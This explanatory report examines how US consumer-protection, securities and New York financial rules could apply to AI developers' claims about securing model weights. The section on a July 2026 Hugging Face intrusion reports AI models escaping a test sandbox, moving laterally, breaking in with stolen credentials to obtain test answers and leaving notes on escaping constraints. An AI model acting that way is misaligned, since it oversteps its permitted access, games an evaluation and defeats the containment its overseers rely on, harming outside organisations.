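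The official's argument would be harder to apply to a silent theft. If a foreign service copied a model's weights a week before launch, nothing would have happened on the EU market yet. The Office could ask about the theft after the launch, when the company would have to show that its protection was adequate. If the company never launched the model, the Office would have no case under Scannell's reading.

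## When a false security promise is deception: the FTC and state attorneys general

In the United States, the main federal law against false security claims is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which long predates AI and prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that misdescribed how they protect data. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws. Under these laws, a false statement about security can cost a developer money, though the laws don't specify what a developer must say about its security.

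### What makes a statement deceptive

The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* sets out three elements of deception. A company must have said, done or left out something likely to mislead. The consumers likely to be misled must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, reasoning that companies don't usually make claims they expect customers to ignore.

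The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a hacker got in. Section 5 also has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53. If the developer with the forgotten second copy advertised that every copy needed two approvals, the advertisement would be false from the day it appeared, even if no thief ever found the copy. In 2002 the FTC brought such a case against Microsoft over Passport, a service that stored people's login details. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had exaggerated the service's security, though it had found no breach.

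Vague wording protects a developer less under this test than under the frameworks laws, because the FTC asks what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean. Twitter's privacy policy said it used "administrative, physical, and electronic measures" to protect users' information. In a case it settled in 2011, the FTC alleged that this was misleading because Twitter had given almost all its employees administrative control of the system and let them use weak passwords. A developer that promises "appropriate" security could face a similar argument if it neglected basic safeguards. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had ordinary commercial security and lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service, because "appropriate" security doesn't clearly mean security that could stop one.

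Unfairness is a separate charge that doesn't depend on any statement. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A company that says nothing about security can therefore still break the law, but the FTC has to prove much more about harm than in a deception case.

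### Zoom's encryption claims

The FTC's 2020 complaint against Zoom shows how one technical fact can disprove a security promise. Zoom had told users since at least 2016 that it protected their meetings with "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". End-to-end encryption means only the people in a conversation hold the keys to decode it. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have let it read the content of meetings, and it secured some meetings with weaker encryption than it advertised. The FTC also alleged that Zoom left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, although it had promised to encrypt them as soon as a meeting ended.

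Outsiders found the main problem before the FTC acted. In spring 2020 The Intercept reported that Zoom's meetings weren't end-to-end encrypted. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then examined the app's traffic and found that Zoom's servers generated the encryption keys. It could do this because anyone could install the app and record what it transmitted. Zoom acknowledged that its use of the term "end-to-end encryption" differed from the commonly accepted one.

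Zoom settled without paying the FTC anything, and no court ruled on the allegations. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement gave nothing to the customers Zoom had misled.

A promise about model weights can be as precise as Zoom's, but outsiders can't check it the same way. Customers never receive the access software, the storage registry or the weights, so a researcher has nothing to install and examine.

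### How far the FTC's authority goes

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by the hotel group Wyndham and upheld the FTC's power to treat poor security as an unfair practice. The FTC alleged that hackers had broken into Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009, taken payment card data from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that it had never had fair notice of what security the FTC required. The court answered that the company only needed notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, and that weighing the costs and benefits of better security would have given it that notice.

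The court also rejected the idea that the hackers' crimes excused Wyndham. A company can be liable for harm it could foresee even if a criminal is the more direct cause. This would matter in a case about stolen model weights, where a thief and a later attacker might both come between the developer's weak security and the harm.

LabMD, a medical laboratory, won on a narrower point three years later. The FTC had ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme after a file with personal information about some 9,300 people leaked through file-sharing software on a LabMD computer. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but threw out the order because it was too vague to enforce. The order didn't prohibit any particular practice, so a judge asked to punish a violation would have had no fixed standard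 to apply and could have ended up supervising the company's security.

After *LabMD*, the FTC can accuse a company of unreasonable security in general terms, but its orders have to be specific about what the company must do. A court would probably reject an order telling an AI developer to protect its weights "adequately", but would be much more likely to uphold one requiring the developer to keep a complete registry of copies and get two approvals for each copy.

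### Twenty years of assessments

The FTC usually settles security cases with an order that lasts up to 20 years. The company must stop making false claims and run a written security programme. An outside assessor examines the programme soon after the order takes effect and then every two years. Since 2019, the orders have generally also required a senior executive to certify compliance every year.

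These terms matter more than the immediate penalty, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Once a company breaks an order, the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Such an order would also require an AI developer to undergo regular outside security assessments, which California and New York don't require by statute.

Facebook's record is the best-known test of the assessments. Under a 2012 order, the company hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to assess its privacy programme every two years. Meanwhile, an app collected data on up to 87 million users, mostly friends of the people who installed it, and its developer passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, but PwC's report for the two years to February 2017 still concluded that Facebook's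 privacy controls were working effectively. In 2018, journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee revealed the scale of the problem to the public.

PwC may have done its work carefully, but it assessed controls that Facebook had chosen and relied heavily on management's assertions about them. For part of the period, Facebook's rules also let apps collect data about users' friends, so a control could work as designed and still allow the harvesting. Similarly, an assessor of weight security who checked only the systems on the developer's list could miss a forgotten copy of the weights.

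The FTC tightened the arrangement in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the earlier order. Under the new terms, the assessor must not rely mainly on management's assertions, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The stricter rules seem to have produced a more critical assessment, though one company's experience isn't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from the publicity.

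The FTC's more recent cases still follow the older pattern. In 2025 it finalised an order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy, which it accused of failing to keep track of its equipment and software, among other lapses. An AI developer that forgot about a cluster holding a copy of its model weights would be making the same kind of mistake. In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Illusory Systems, a cryptocurrency company that had advertised a "security-first" approach before hackers stole about $186 million through its software. In both cases attackers had got in before the FTC acted. There appears to be no public FTC case about how an AI developer protects its model weights.

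### Who is deceived when someone steals the weights?

Section 5 is harder to apply to model weights than to Zoom because the people who rely on the security promise are often not the people harmed by a theft. Someone who copies a model takes nothing from the people who chat with it, and the service keeps running as before.

| Who might complain | What a theft could cost them | How well the law fits |
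|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriber | Usually nothing directly | Deception fits poorly, because the claim may not affect the purchase |
| Business that trained a custom version on its own data | The stolen weights may reveal some of that data | Deception fits well if the developer promised to protect them |
| Buyer who chose a developer for its caution | The safety it thought it was paying for | Deception is plausible, but hard to prove |
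| Victim of an attack that used the stolen model | Money, data or physical safety | Unfairness fits better, because the victim may never have read the claim |

A security claim is likely to be easiest to prove material when the customers are businesses. The FTC treats business customers as consumers, and in 2016 it settled with Henry Schein, which had exaggerated the encryption in software it sold to dentists. A bank or hospital that builds a service on a custom model may well ask how the model's weights are secured before it signs a contract, which would help show that the claim was material. By contrast, few people read a frontier AI framework before they subscribe to a chatbot. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which would help it here, but the developer could reply that it wrote the framework for regulators.

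State cases about chatbots themselves don't have this difficulty. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. If the allegations are true, the victims are clearly the people who used the product.

An unfairness claim could cover strangers attacked with a stolen model, since they cannot avoid the harm. But the FTC would have to show that the injury was likely and that better security was worth its cost. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard would be worth its cost if a theft caused more than $250 million in harm on average, because 2 percent of $250 million is $5 million. Nobody has reliable figures for this calculation, and the answer might depend mainly on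 whether the thief was an intelligence service that studied the model in secret or a gang that used it for fraud.

The FTC's biggest problem would be finding out that a claim was false. It can demand documents and testimony once it opens an investigation, but it doesn't routinely inspect technology companies, so it needs a reason to start one. Sometimes an insider provides it. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told federal authorities that the company had never complied with its 2011 FTC order, which Twitter disputed. Outside assessors had by then been examining the company for about a decade. If a developer's model weights were stolen, the FTC might have no reason to investigate, because it's possible that nobody outside the company would notice the theft.

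### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noticed a break-in that OpenAI's models had carried out. OpenAI was measuring how good the models were at hacking, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. According to KQED, the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

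The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as lasting about two and a half days and involving hundreds of AI agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

The incident was a containment failure in which the models got out, and the public accounts don't describe anyone stealing OpenAI's weights. In a theft, an outsider breaks in or an insider takes the weights. But some of the same controls are meant to prevent both, such as dividing up the network, restricting administrators' access and monitoring outgoing data.

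### What the states demanded

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3 that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop testing whether models could carry out complex hacking attacks until it could show that the tests were under control. Such a letter doesn't compel a company to answer, but it does make destroying the records legally risky.

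Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. In its announcement, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the investigation would determine whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated August 20, contains 16 requests. The ones about safeguards require OpenAI to:

- describe in detail every safety measure it used in the testing that led to the intrusion, and produce all documents about those measures (requests 5 and 6);
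- name every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents (requests 8 and 9);
- explain through its records what it did after models reportedly left notes on how to escape its internal constraints (request 13);
- produce all policies, procedures and oversight records meant to keep any evaluation of its models safe, including any concerns that such safeguards were missing (request 14).

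Some of these requests go well beyond the July incident. The names of employees who complained may be the most useful item, because investigators can question those people and a company can't easily change what they remember. Someone at OpenAI must also swear that the search for records was complete and that nobody has concealed or altered anything. But the subpoena gets the state only documents and written answers, so Alabama officials can't use it to test a sandbox.

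Alabama doesn't ask how OpenAI protects its weights from theft, but Request 7 might cover the weights themselves. It covers "all materials" about the unreleased model, and the subpoena defines a document as any record, however the company stores it. The instructions call for delivery on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive. Alabama presumably doesn't want OpenAI to mail it a copy of one of the world's most capable hacking models, and OpenAI would surely object, but a subpoena about unsafe handling of AI could have excluded the weights.

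OpenAI's answers were due on September 14. Two days later Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel who signed the subpoena, told CBS News that Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". Knowles (2026) writes in *Katherine Robertson* that the state wanted to establish what had happened, and how OpenAI would fix it, before deciding whether to take legal action. Alabama doesn't appear to have announced a decision since.

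### California's lawsuit

California's investigation, which included the September subpoena, led to a lawsuit on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about strong sandboxes and constant monitoring while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state is seeking a court order, civil penalties and other remedies. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute but not SB 53, under which the state had decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident.

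The Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General sue over statements that are likely to deceive the public, without proving that any particular person relied on them. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation.

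The nuisance claim doesn't depend on who was deceived, since a public nuisance is a harm to the community. It could therefore cover strangers whose systems a developer's models might attack. OpenAI could argue that unsafe testing isn't the kind of harm the statute covers, or that the danger to the wider public was too speculative.

Private groups have also used the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined in November, targets OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs in California must have lost money or property as a result of the practice. A group worried about the theft of model weights would have trouble showing such a loss before anyone had used the stolen model.

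OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also said it would keep sharing information with the Attorney General. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

California has been preparing for cases like this. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. His office had also negotiated with OpenAI over its corporate restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", a summary too general to test.

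### How much the investigators learned

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office in response to subpoenas that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office similarly complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for, although its answers did reveal flaws in how it had set up the sandbox.

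A court can order OpenAI to hand over more evidence as the lawsuit proceeds. The logs would be particularly useful for judging whether the company monitored its tests as closely as it said. They could also help investigators assess weight security, because the state alleges that agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. That access might have extended to the weights, depending on which systems it covered. The allegation doesn't show that anyone copied the weights, but it gives investigators a reason to check what the administrator accounts could reach.

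Regulators investigating weight theft would struggle to find an outside witness like Hugging Face. Its staff saw the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and published a technical account, which the attorneys general cited in their letter. If a spy copies a model from OpenAI's servers, OpenAI is the only victim with logs to examine.

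## What investors must be told: SEC rules and the SolarWinds case

If a spy copies a model and the only evidence is in the developer's logs, the public will learn of the theft only if the developer has to report it. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, has required companies whose shares trade in the United States to make reports of this kind. The rules are meant to inform investors, so they apply whether or not a hack injures anyone. The SEC can also sue companies for misleading investors about their security, as it did with the software company SolarWinds in 2023.

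### Reporting a hack

The SEC (2023) adopted the rules because, according to NIRI's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management*, it found that companies were still disclosing too little despite its 2011 and 2018 guidance.

A company must report a hack within four business days of judging it material, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* explains. A hack is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days start when the company decides the hack is material, not when it discovers the hack, but it can't unreasonably delay deciding.

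The SEC's rules could cover a foreign intelligence service's silent theft of model weights, which developers don't have to report to California or New York. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, the SEC defines an incident as any unauthorised occurrence on a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality of the information there. Copying the weights clearly fits this definition, so a listed developer would only have to decide whether the theft was material.

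The developer could argue that the theft wasn't material because it still has the original weights, customers have noticed nothing, and a newer model will replace the stolen one within months. But the SEC told companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitiveness as well as immediate financial losses. A company whose main product is the stolen model would struggle to make this argument. Microsoft or Alphabet could make it more easily, because one model is a small part of their business. The rule is therefore weakest for the largest companies, even though a stolen model is just as dangerous to the public regardless of who trained it.

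A company can also delay its report if the US Attorney General determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days on national security grounds. A developer that judged the theft material on July 1 might not have to tell the public until early November, or later if the SEC granted a further exemption.

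Microsoft's 2024 disclosures show how a company can report an attack by a state-backed group. In January, it said such a group had taken emails from some of its senior leaders. In March, it added that the group had used what it found to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories. Investors learned roughly who had broken in and what kind of material was affected, but not which code the group had reached. Microsoft said the hack had not materially affected its operations, so it may have disclosed more than the rules required.

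### The yearly description

The rules also require companies to explain in each annual report their processes for managing cyber risks "in sufficient detail for a reasonable investor to understand those processes", according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity*. They must state whether they use outside assessors and monitor risks from suppliers, how the board oversees the work, and what expertise the responsible managers have.

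The rule refers to a company's processes "if any", so a company with none could comply by saying so. Like California's law, the rule requires a description but sets no minimum level of protection.

Companies don't have to describe their systems in technical detail. When they report a hack, they may also leave out specifics about their networks, vulnerabilities and planned response if disclosing them would make it harder to recover. These exemptions are sensible, but they leave outsiders very little to check. An AI developer could accurately write that it hires independent assessors and briefs a board committee every quarter. A reader couldn't tell who the assessors were, whether they had examined the systems that hold the weights, or what they had found. The developer with a forgotten copy of the weights on a second cluster could publish the same paragraph as one that had tracked down every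 copy.

The description still has some value, because a false one can lead to a fraud case.

### Which AI developers the rules cover

The rules cover Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because they are listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have operated as private companies outside the rules, but press reports in late 2025 described both as preparing for possible listings. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, when SpaceX was planning its own listing. The reporting rules apply to private companies like these once their registration for a public share sale takes effect.

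A private company can keep a hack quiet more easily than a listed one. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives told employees but not the public, and The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. Under current rules, a listed company would at least have to decide whether such a breach was material.

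The federal ban on securities fraud also covers sales of private shares. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing company that had never listed its shares. A private AI developer could face a fraud case if it misled investors about how well it protected its models.

### The attempt to repeal the rules

The reporting rules were still in force in June 2026, when American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* described a campaign to repeal them. In May 2025 the main US banking groups had asked the SEC, in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management*, to change the incident rule. In April 2026 they also asked it to drop the yearly description.

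The SEC's leadership is somewhat sympathetic to shorter disclosures. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments on how to remove immaterial information from the rulebook that contains the yearly cybersecurity description, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying that description, according to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. By November the overhaul had produced a proposal on executive pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The SEC appears not to have made a final decision on the cybersecurity rules.

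The banks argue that they already report hacks confidentially to their own regulators, and that attackers can learn from a public report that a company is vulnerable. This argument is reasonable for banks but weaker for AI developers, which no comparable US regulator supervises. If the SEC repealed the incident rule, it would remove one of the few US rules that might reveal a theft outsiders would otherwise not notice.

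The groups also say that companies would still disclose material hacks under the older guidance, according to InvestmentNews' *Rethink cybersecurity disclosure rule, SIFMA urges SEC*. The SEC found that guidance inadequate in 2023.

### The hack of SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their computer networks. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system SolarWinds used to assemble Orion and hid malicious code in updates that went out in spring 2020. As many as 18,000 customers installed an infected update. The hackers then used the code to target a much smaller group, including dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices*.

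The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. SolarWinds disclosed the hack on December 14, and its share price had fallen about 35 percent by the end of the month.

SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website since late 2017 and used it to answer customers' questions. In it, the company said it gave staff access only to the systems they needed and enforced complex passwords. It also said it monitored its network, developed software securely and followed a US government security framework.

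SolarWinds's own staff had described its security quite differently. According to the SEC, the security chief, Timothy Brown, warned in presentations in 2018 and 2019 that the company's critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state" and that access to critical systems was "inappropriate". An engineer had warned that the remote access set-up was "not very secure", and the password for one server was "solarwinds123".

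On October 30, 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud. The agency had never sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident before, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*. SolarWinds replied in *Transparency, Information Sharing, and Collaboration* that it had maintained appropriate security controls before the hack, and called the lawsuit misguided.

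### What the judge decided

On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on which claims could go ahead. At this stage he had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether SolarWinds had lied.

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement | Could proceed against SolarWinds and Brown | Internal records contradicted specific claims about access and passwords |
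| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | Too general for a reasonable investor to rely on |
| Risk warnings in SEC filings | Dismissed | They warned investors of the danger clearly enough |
| The first report of the hack | Dismissed | It conveyed how serious the hack was, only two days after SolarWinds learned of it |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity |
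| Disclosure controls | Dismissed | SolarWinds had a process for escalating incidents, and mistakes in using it weren't enough |

The Security Statement claims survived because the SEC could compare sentences on the website with internal documents on the same topics. If staff routinely had administrator rights they didn't need, SolarWinds didn't limit access to what people needed, as the statement claimed it did. The judge found the allegations about access and passwords sufficient, so he didn't have to decide whether each of the other three topics could have supported a case by itself.

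SolarWinds's podcasts and press releases made claims that were too vague to check, such as that it placed a premium on security, since a company can care about security and still be bad at it. US courts call such statements "puffery" and don't treat them as fraud. AI developers' frameworks also contain both checkable and uncheckable statements. Under this ruling, a developer that promised "appropriate" security would have a good defence, while one that promised two approvals for every copy of its weights could lose if its records showed copies made without them.

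SolarWinds argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors. The judge wasn't persuaded, because the statement was on a public website where investors could read it. An AI developer would probably fare no better by arguing that it wrote its frontier AI framework only for regulators.

The judge was more lenient about the risk warnings. He reasoned that companies needn't describe their risks as specifically as possible, partly because the details could help attackers. Companies can therefore leave their weaknesses out of their filings as long as they don't overstate their security.

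### Why the accounting claim mattered

The SEC's claim about accounting controls was its broadest, because it didn't depend on anything SolarWinds had said. A 1977 law requires listed companies to have internal accounting controls that allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that source code was one of SolarWinds' most important assets, and that protecting it poorly therefore broke the law.

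Model weights are an equally important asset for an AI developer. If the argument had succeeded, the SEC could have penalised a listed developer for letting an administrator acting alone copy the weights, even if the developer had never promised to prevent this. The judge held that the law concerns controls that keep a company's financial accounts accurate, which cybersecurity controls generally don't do.

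The SEC had already used this argument against the printing company R.R. Donnelley, which paid about $2.1 million a month before the ruling to settle charges over its disclosure and internal controls. Engelmayer's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so a future SEC could make the argument again. For now, the SEC has a much better case against a developer that misdescribes how it secures its model weights than against one that simply has poor security.

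### Four companies that played down the hack

In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies that the same Russian hackers had broken into. Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures about the impact of the SolarWinds attack* lists the penalties.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described hacks as a hypothetical risk after it had suffered two |
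| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned a "limited number" of emails but not the files the hackers had also reached |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described its risks in generic terms although it knew of the break-in |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It left out how much the hackers had taken and what kind of code |

Unisys received the highest penalty partly because the SEC also accused it of lacking proper procedures for deciding what to disclose. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, the SEC charged all four companies with negligence, so it didn't have to show that anyone meant to mislead investors.

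The Mimecast case is the closest to a theft of model weights. The company disclosed that the hackers had downloaded some of its source code, but described the code as incomplete and insufficient to run its service. The SEC objected that the hackers had taken more than half of the code for some important functions. An AI developer could face the same dispute if a thief copied 90 percent of a model and the developer disclosed only that "part of" it had been copied.

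The Check Point settlement is hard to reconcile with the ruling three months earlier. Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) points out that the SEC faulted Check Point's risk disclosure for being generic, whereas Engelmayer had accepted fairly general warnings from SolarWinds. Because Check Point settled, no court decided whether the SEC was right.

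Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They called the cases "a hindsight review to second-guess the disclosure", as Perkins Coie reports, and thought the missing details were immaterial. They also worried that companies would respond by filling their reports with unimportant incidents. Their point about hindsight is fair for Avaya, because investors might not have cared about the extra files. It is weaker for Unisys, which had already been hacked when it described hacks as hypothetical.

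### The case ends without a verdict

SolarWinds, Brown and the SEC announced a settlement in principle on July 2, 2025, but never completed it. On November 20, the SEC permanently dropped its remaining claims. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), the only condition was that the defendants give up any claims against the government over the lawsuit.

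The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that dismissing the case was an exercise of its discretion and didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Morrison Foerster nevertheless reads the dismissal as a retreat from aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. Winston & Strawn adds in *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* that the SEC's enforcement actions fell sharply in 2025. The case ended without a court deciding whether the Security Statement was false.

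Investors can sue even when the SEC doesn't. SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to shareholders who had sued over the hack, nearly four times what the SEC collected from the other four companies combined. But shareholders usually sue after a share price falls, so they are unlikely to act on a false statement that nobody has exposed. The Security Statement was online for about three years before the hack drew attention to it.

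### Do such cases teach companies to keep quiet?

American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes security professionals' fear that the SEC would "weaponize" internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. The SEC used Brown's presentations as evidence against him, though they were the kind of frank warning that a good security chief should give.

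The ruling gives companies a reason to say less in public, because it left SolarWinds legally exposed for its detailed statement but not for its vague podcasts. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* concludes that detailed public statements must be complete and accurate, but a cautious lawyer might prefer to delete the details. Business customers put pressure on companies to disclose more, since many won't buy software without specific answers about security.

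The effect on internal records is more worrying, because auditors and investigators depend on them. Some evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits already keeps companies from writing things down. In 2023, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods published a study based on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers and investigators who deal with hacks. They found that lawyers often tell the outside experts who investigate a breach to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all, in case the report ends up in court. Following this advice reduces what a company has to hand over, but it also makes it harder for the company's engineers to learn from the breach.

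This is a good argument against penalising a company merely because its staff recorded a problem, but a much weaker one for tolerating false public statements. Brown's warnings were damaging because they contradicted the company's website, which SolarWinds could have corrected. An internal memo can also help a company that acts on it, since a record of a weakness and its repair is evidence of good faith.

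Suing an individual is harder to judge. It may make security chiefs reluctant to put warnings in writing, but it also gives them a strong reason to refuse to approve marketing claims they know are false.

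## When executives must certify security: New York's financial regulation

In New York's financial industry, security chiefs have a legal duty to refuse to approve false security claims. Every April, the security chief and the chief executive must both sign a statement to the state's Department of Financial Services on whether the company followed the department's cybersecurity rules in the previous year. Companies have filed some version of this statement since 2018, and the department has penalised many of them for filing inaccurate statements.

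### Whom the rules cover and what they require

The rules, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in March 2017. They apply to anyone who needs a licence, charter or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. That includes banks, insurers, mortgage lenders, money transmitters and cryptocurrency firms. Companies with fewer than 20 workers, or with low revenue or assets, are exempt from some requirements.

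The current version comes from the New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), whose last requirements took effect in November 2025. A company must, among other things:

- use multi-factor authentication for everyone who logs in to its systems;
- limit each person's access to what the job requires, and review that access at least once a year;
- have procedures for keeping a complete and accurate inventory of its systems, including who owns each one and where it is;
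- encrypt nonpublic information;
- assess its risks and hire or assign qualified testers to attack its systems, each at least once a year;
- tell the department about a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

The largest companies must also have independent audits, although their own internal auditors can carry them out if management can't influence the findings.

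This list is much more specific than anything in California's SB 53, but it leaves some room for judgement. The security chief can approve in writing a substitute for multi-factor authentication if it is at least about as secure. The same person then signs the yearly statement that the company complied.

### The yearly filing

By April 15, a company must file either a certification that it "materially complied" with the rules during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify every section the company failed to comply with, describe how badly it fell short, and either give a timeline for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the security chief sign whichever document the company files.

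The 2023 amendment introduced both the option to admit noncompliance and the required signatures. Before then, companies had to certify that they were in compliance and had no official form for admitting that they weren't. Neither the chief executive nor the security chief had to sign, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The regulation doesn't define "materially". If a bank overlooks one server that accepts logins with only a password, it has broken the rule on multi-factor authentication. Whether its executives can still certify material compliance probably depends on what the server holds and how long it went unnoticed.

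### How a signature helps a regulator check

A signature proves nothing about security by itself. It helps the department because of three other rules.

A certification must rest on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance, and the company must keep them for five years. The company doesn't file these records (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, *You've Got Mail*, 2025), but it must produce them on request. An examiner can therefore ask what the executives relied on when they signed. If they relied only on a conversation with the head of IT, the certification is defective even if every control was working. The records must also identify any systems that needed material improvement and what the company did about them, which gives the examiner a place to start.

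The department also examines the companies it licenses, sometimes on their premises, without needing to suspect wrongdoing. An examination can end with a list of problems to fix, and the department can impose a larger penalty on a company that ignored an earlier list.

Finally, a wrong certification is itself a violation. Unlike SB 53, Part 500 has no good-faith exception; good faith matters only as one of the factors that affect the size of a penalty.

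### Three certifications that were wrong

In 2019 a hacker got into the email account of an employee at Residential Mortgage Services, a home lender. The employee had approved a login request on her phone although she knew she wasn't logging in. The company blocked the hacker and did nothing more, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. It didn't report the breach to New York's Department of Financial Services, and in 2020 it certified that it had complied with the department's cybersecurity rules throughout 2019. State examiners found the breach during a routine examination in July 2020, and the company paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2021.

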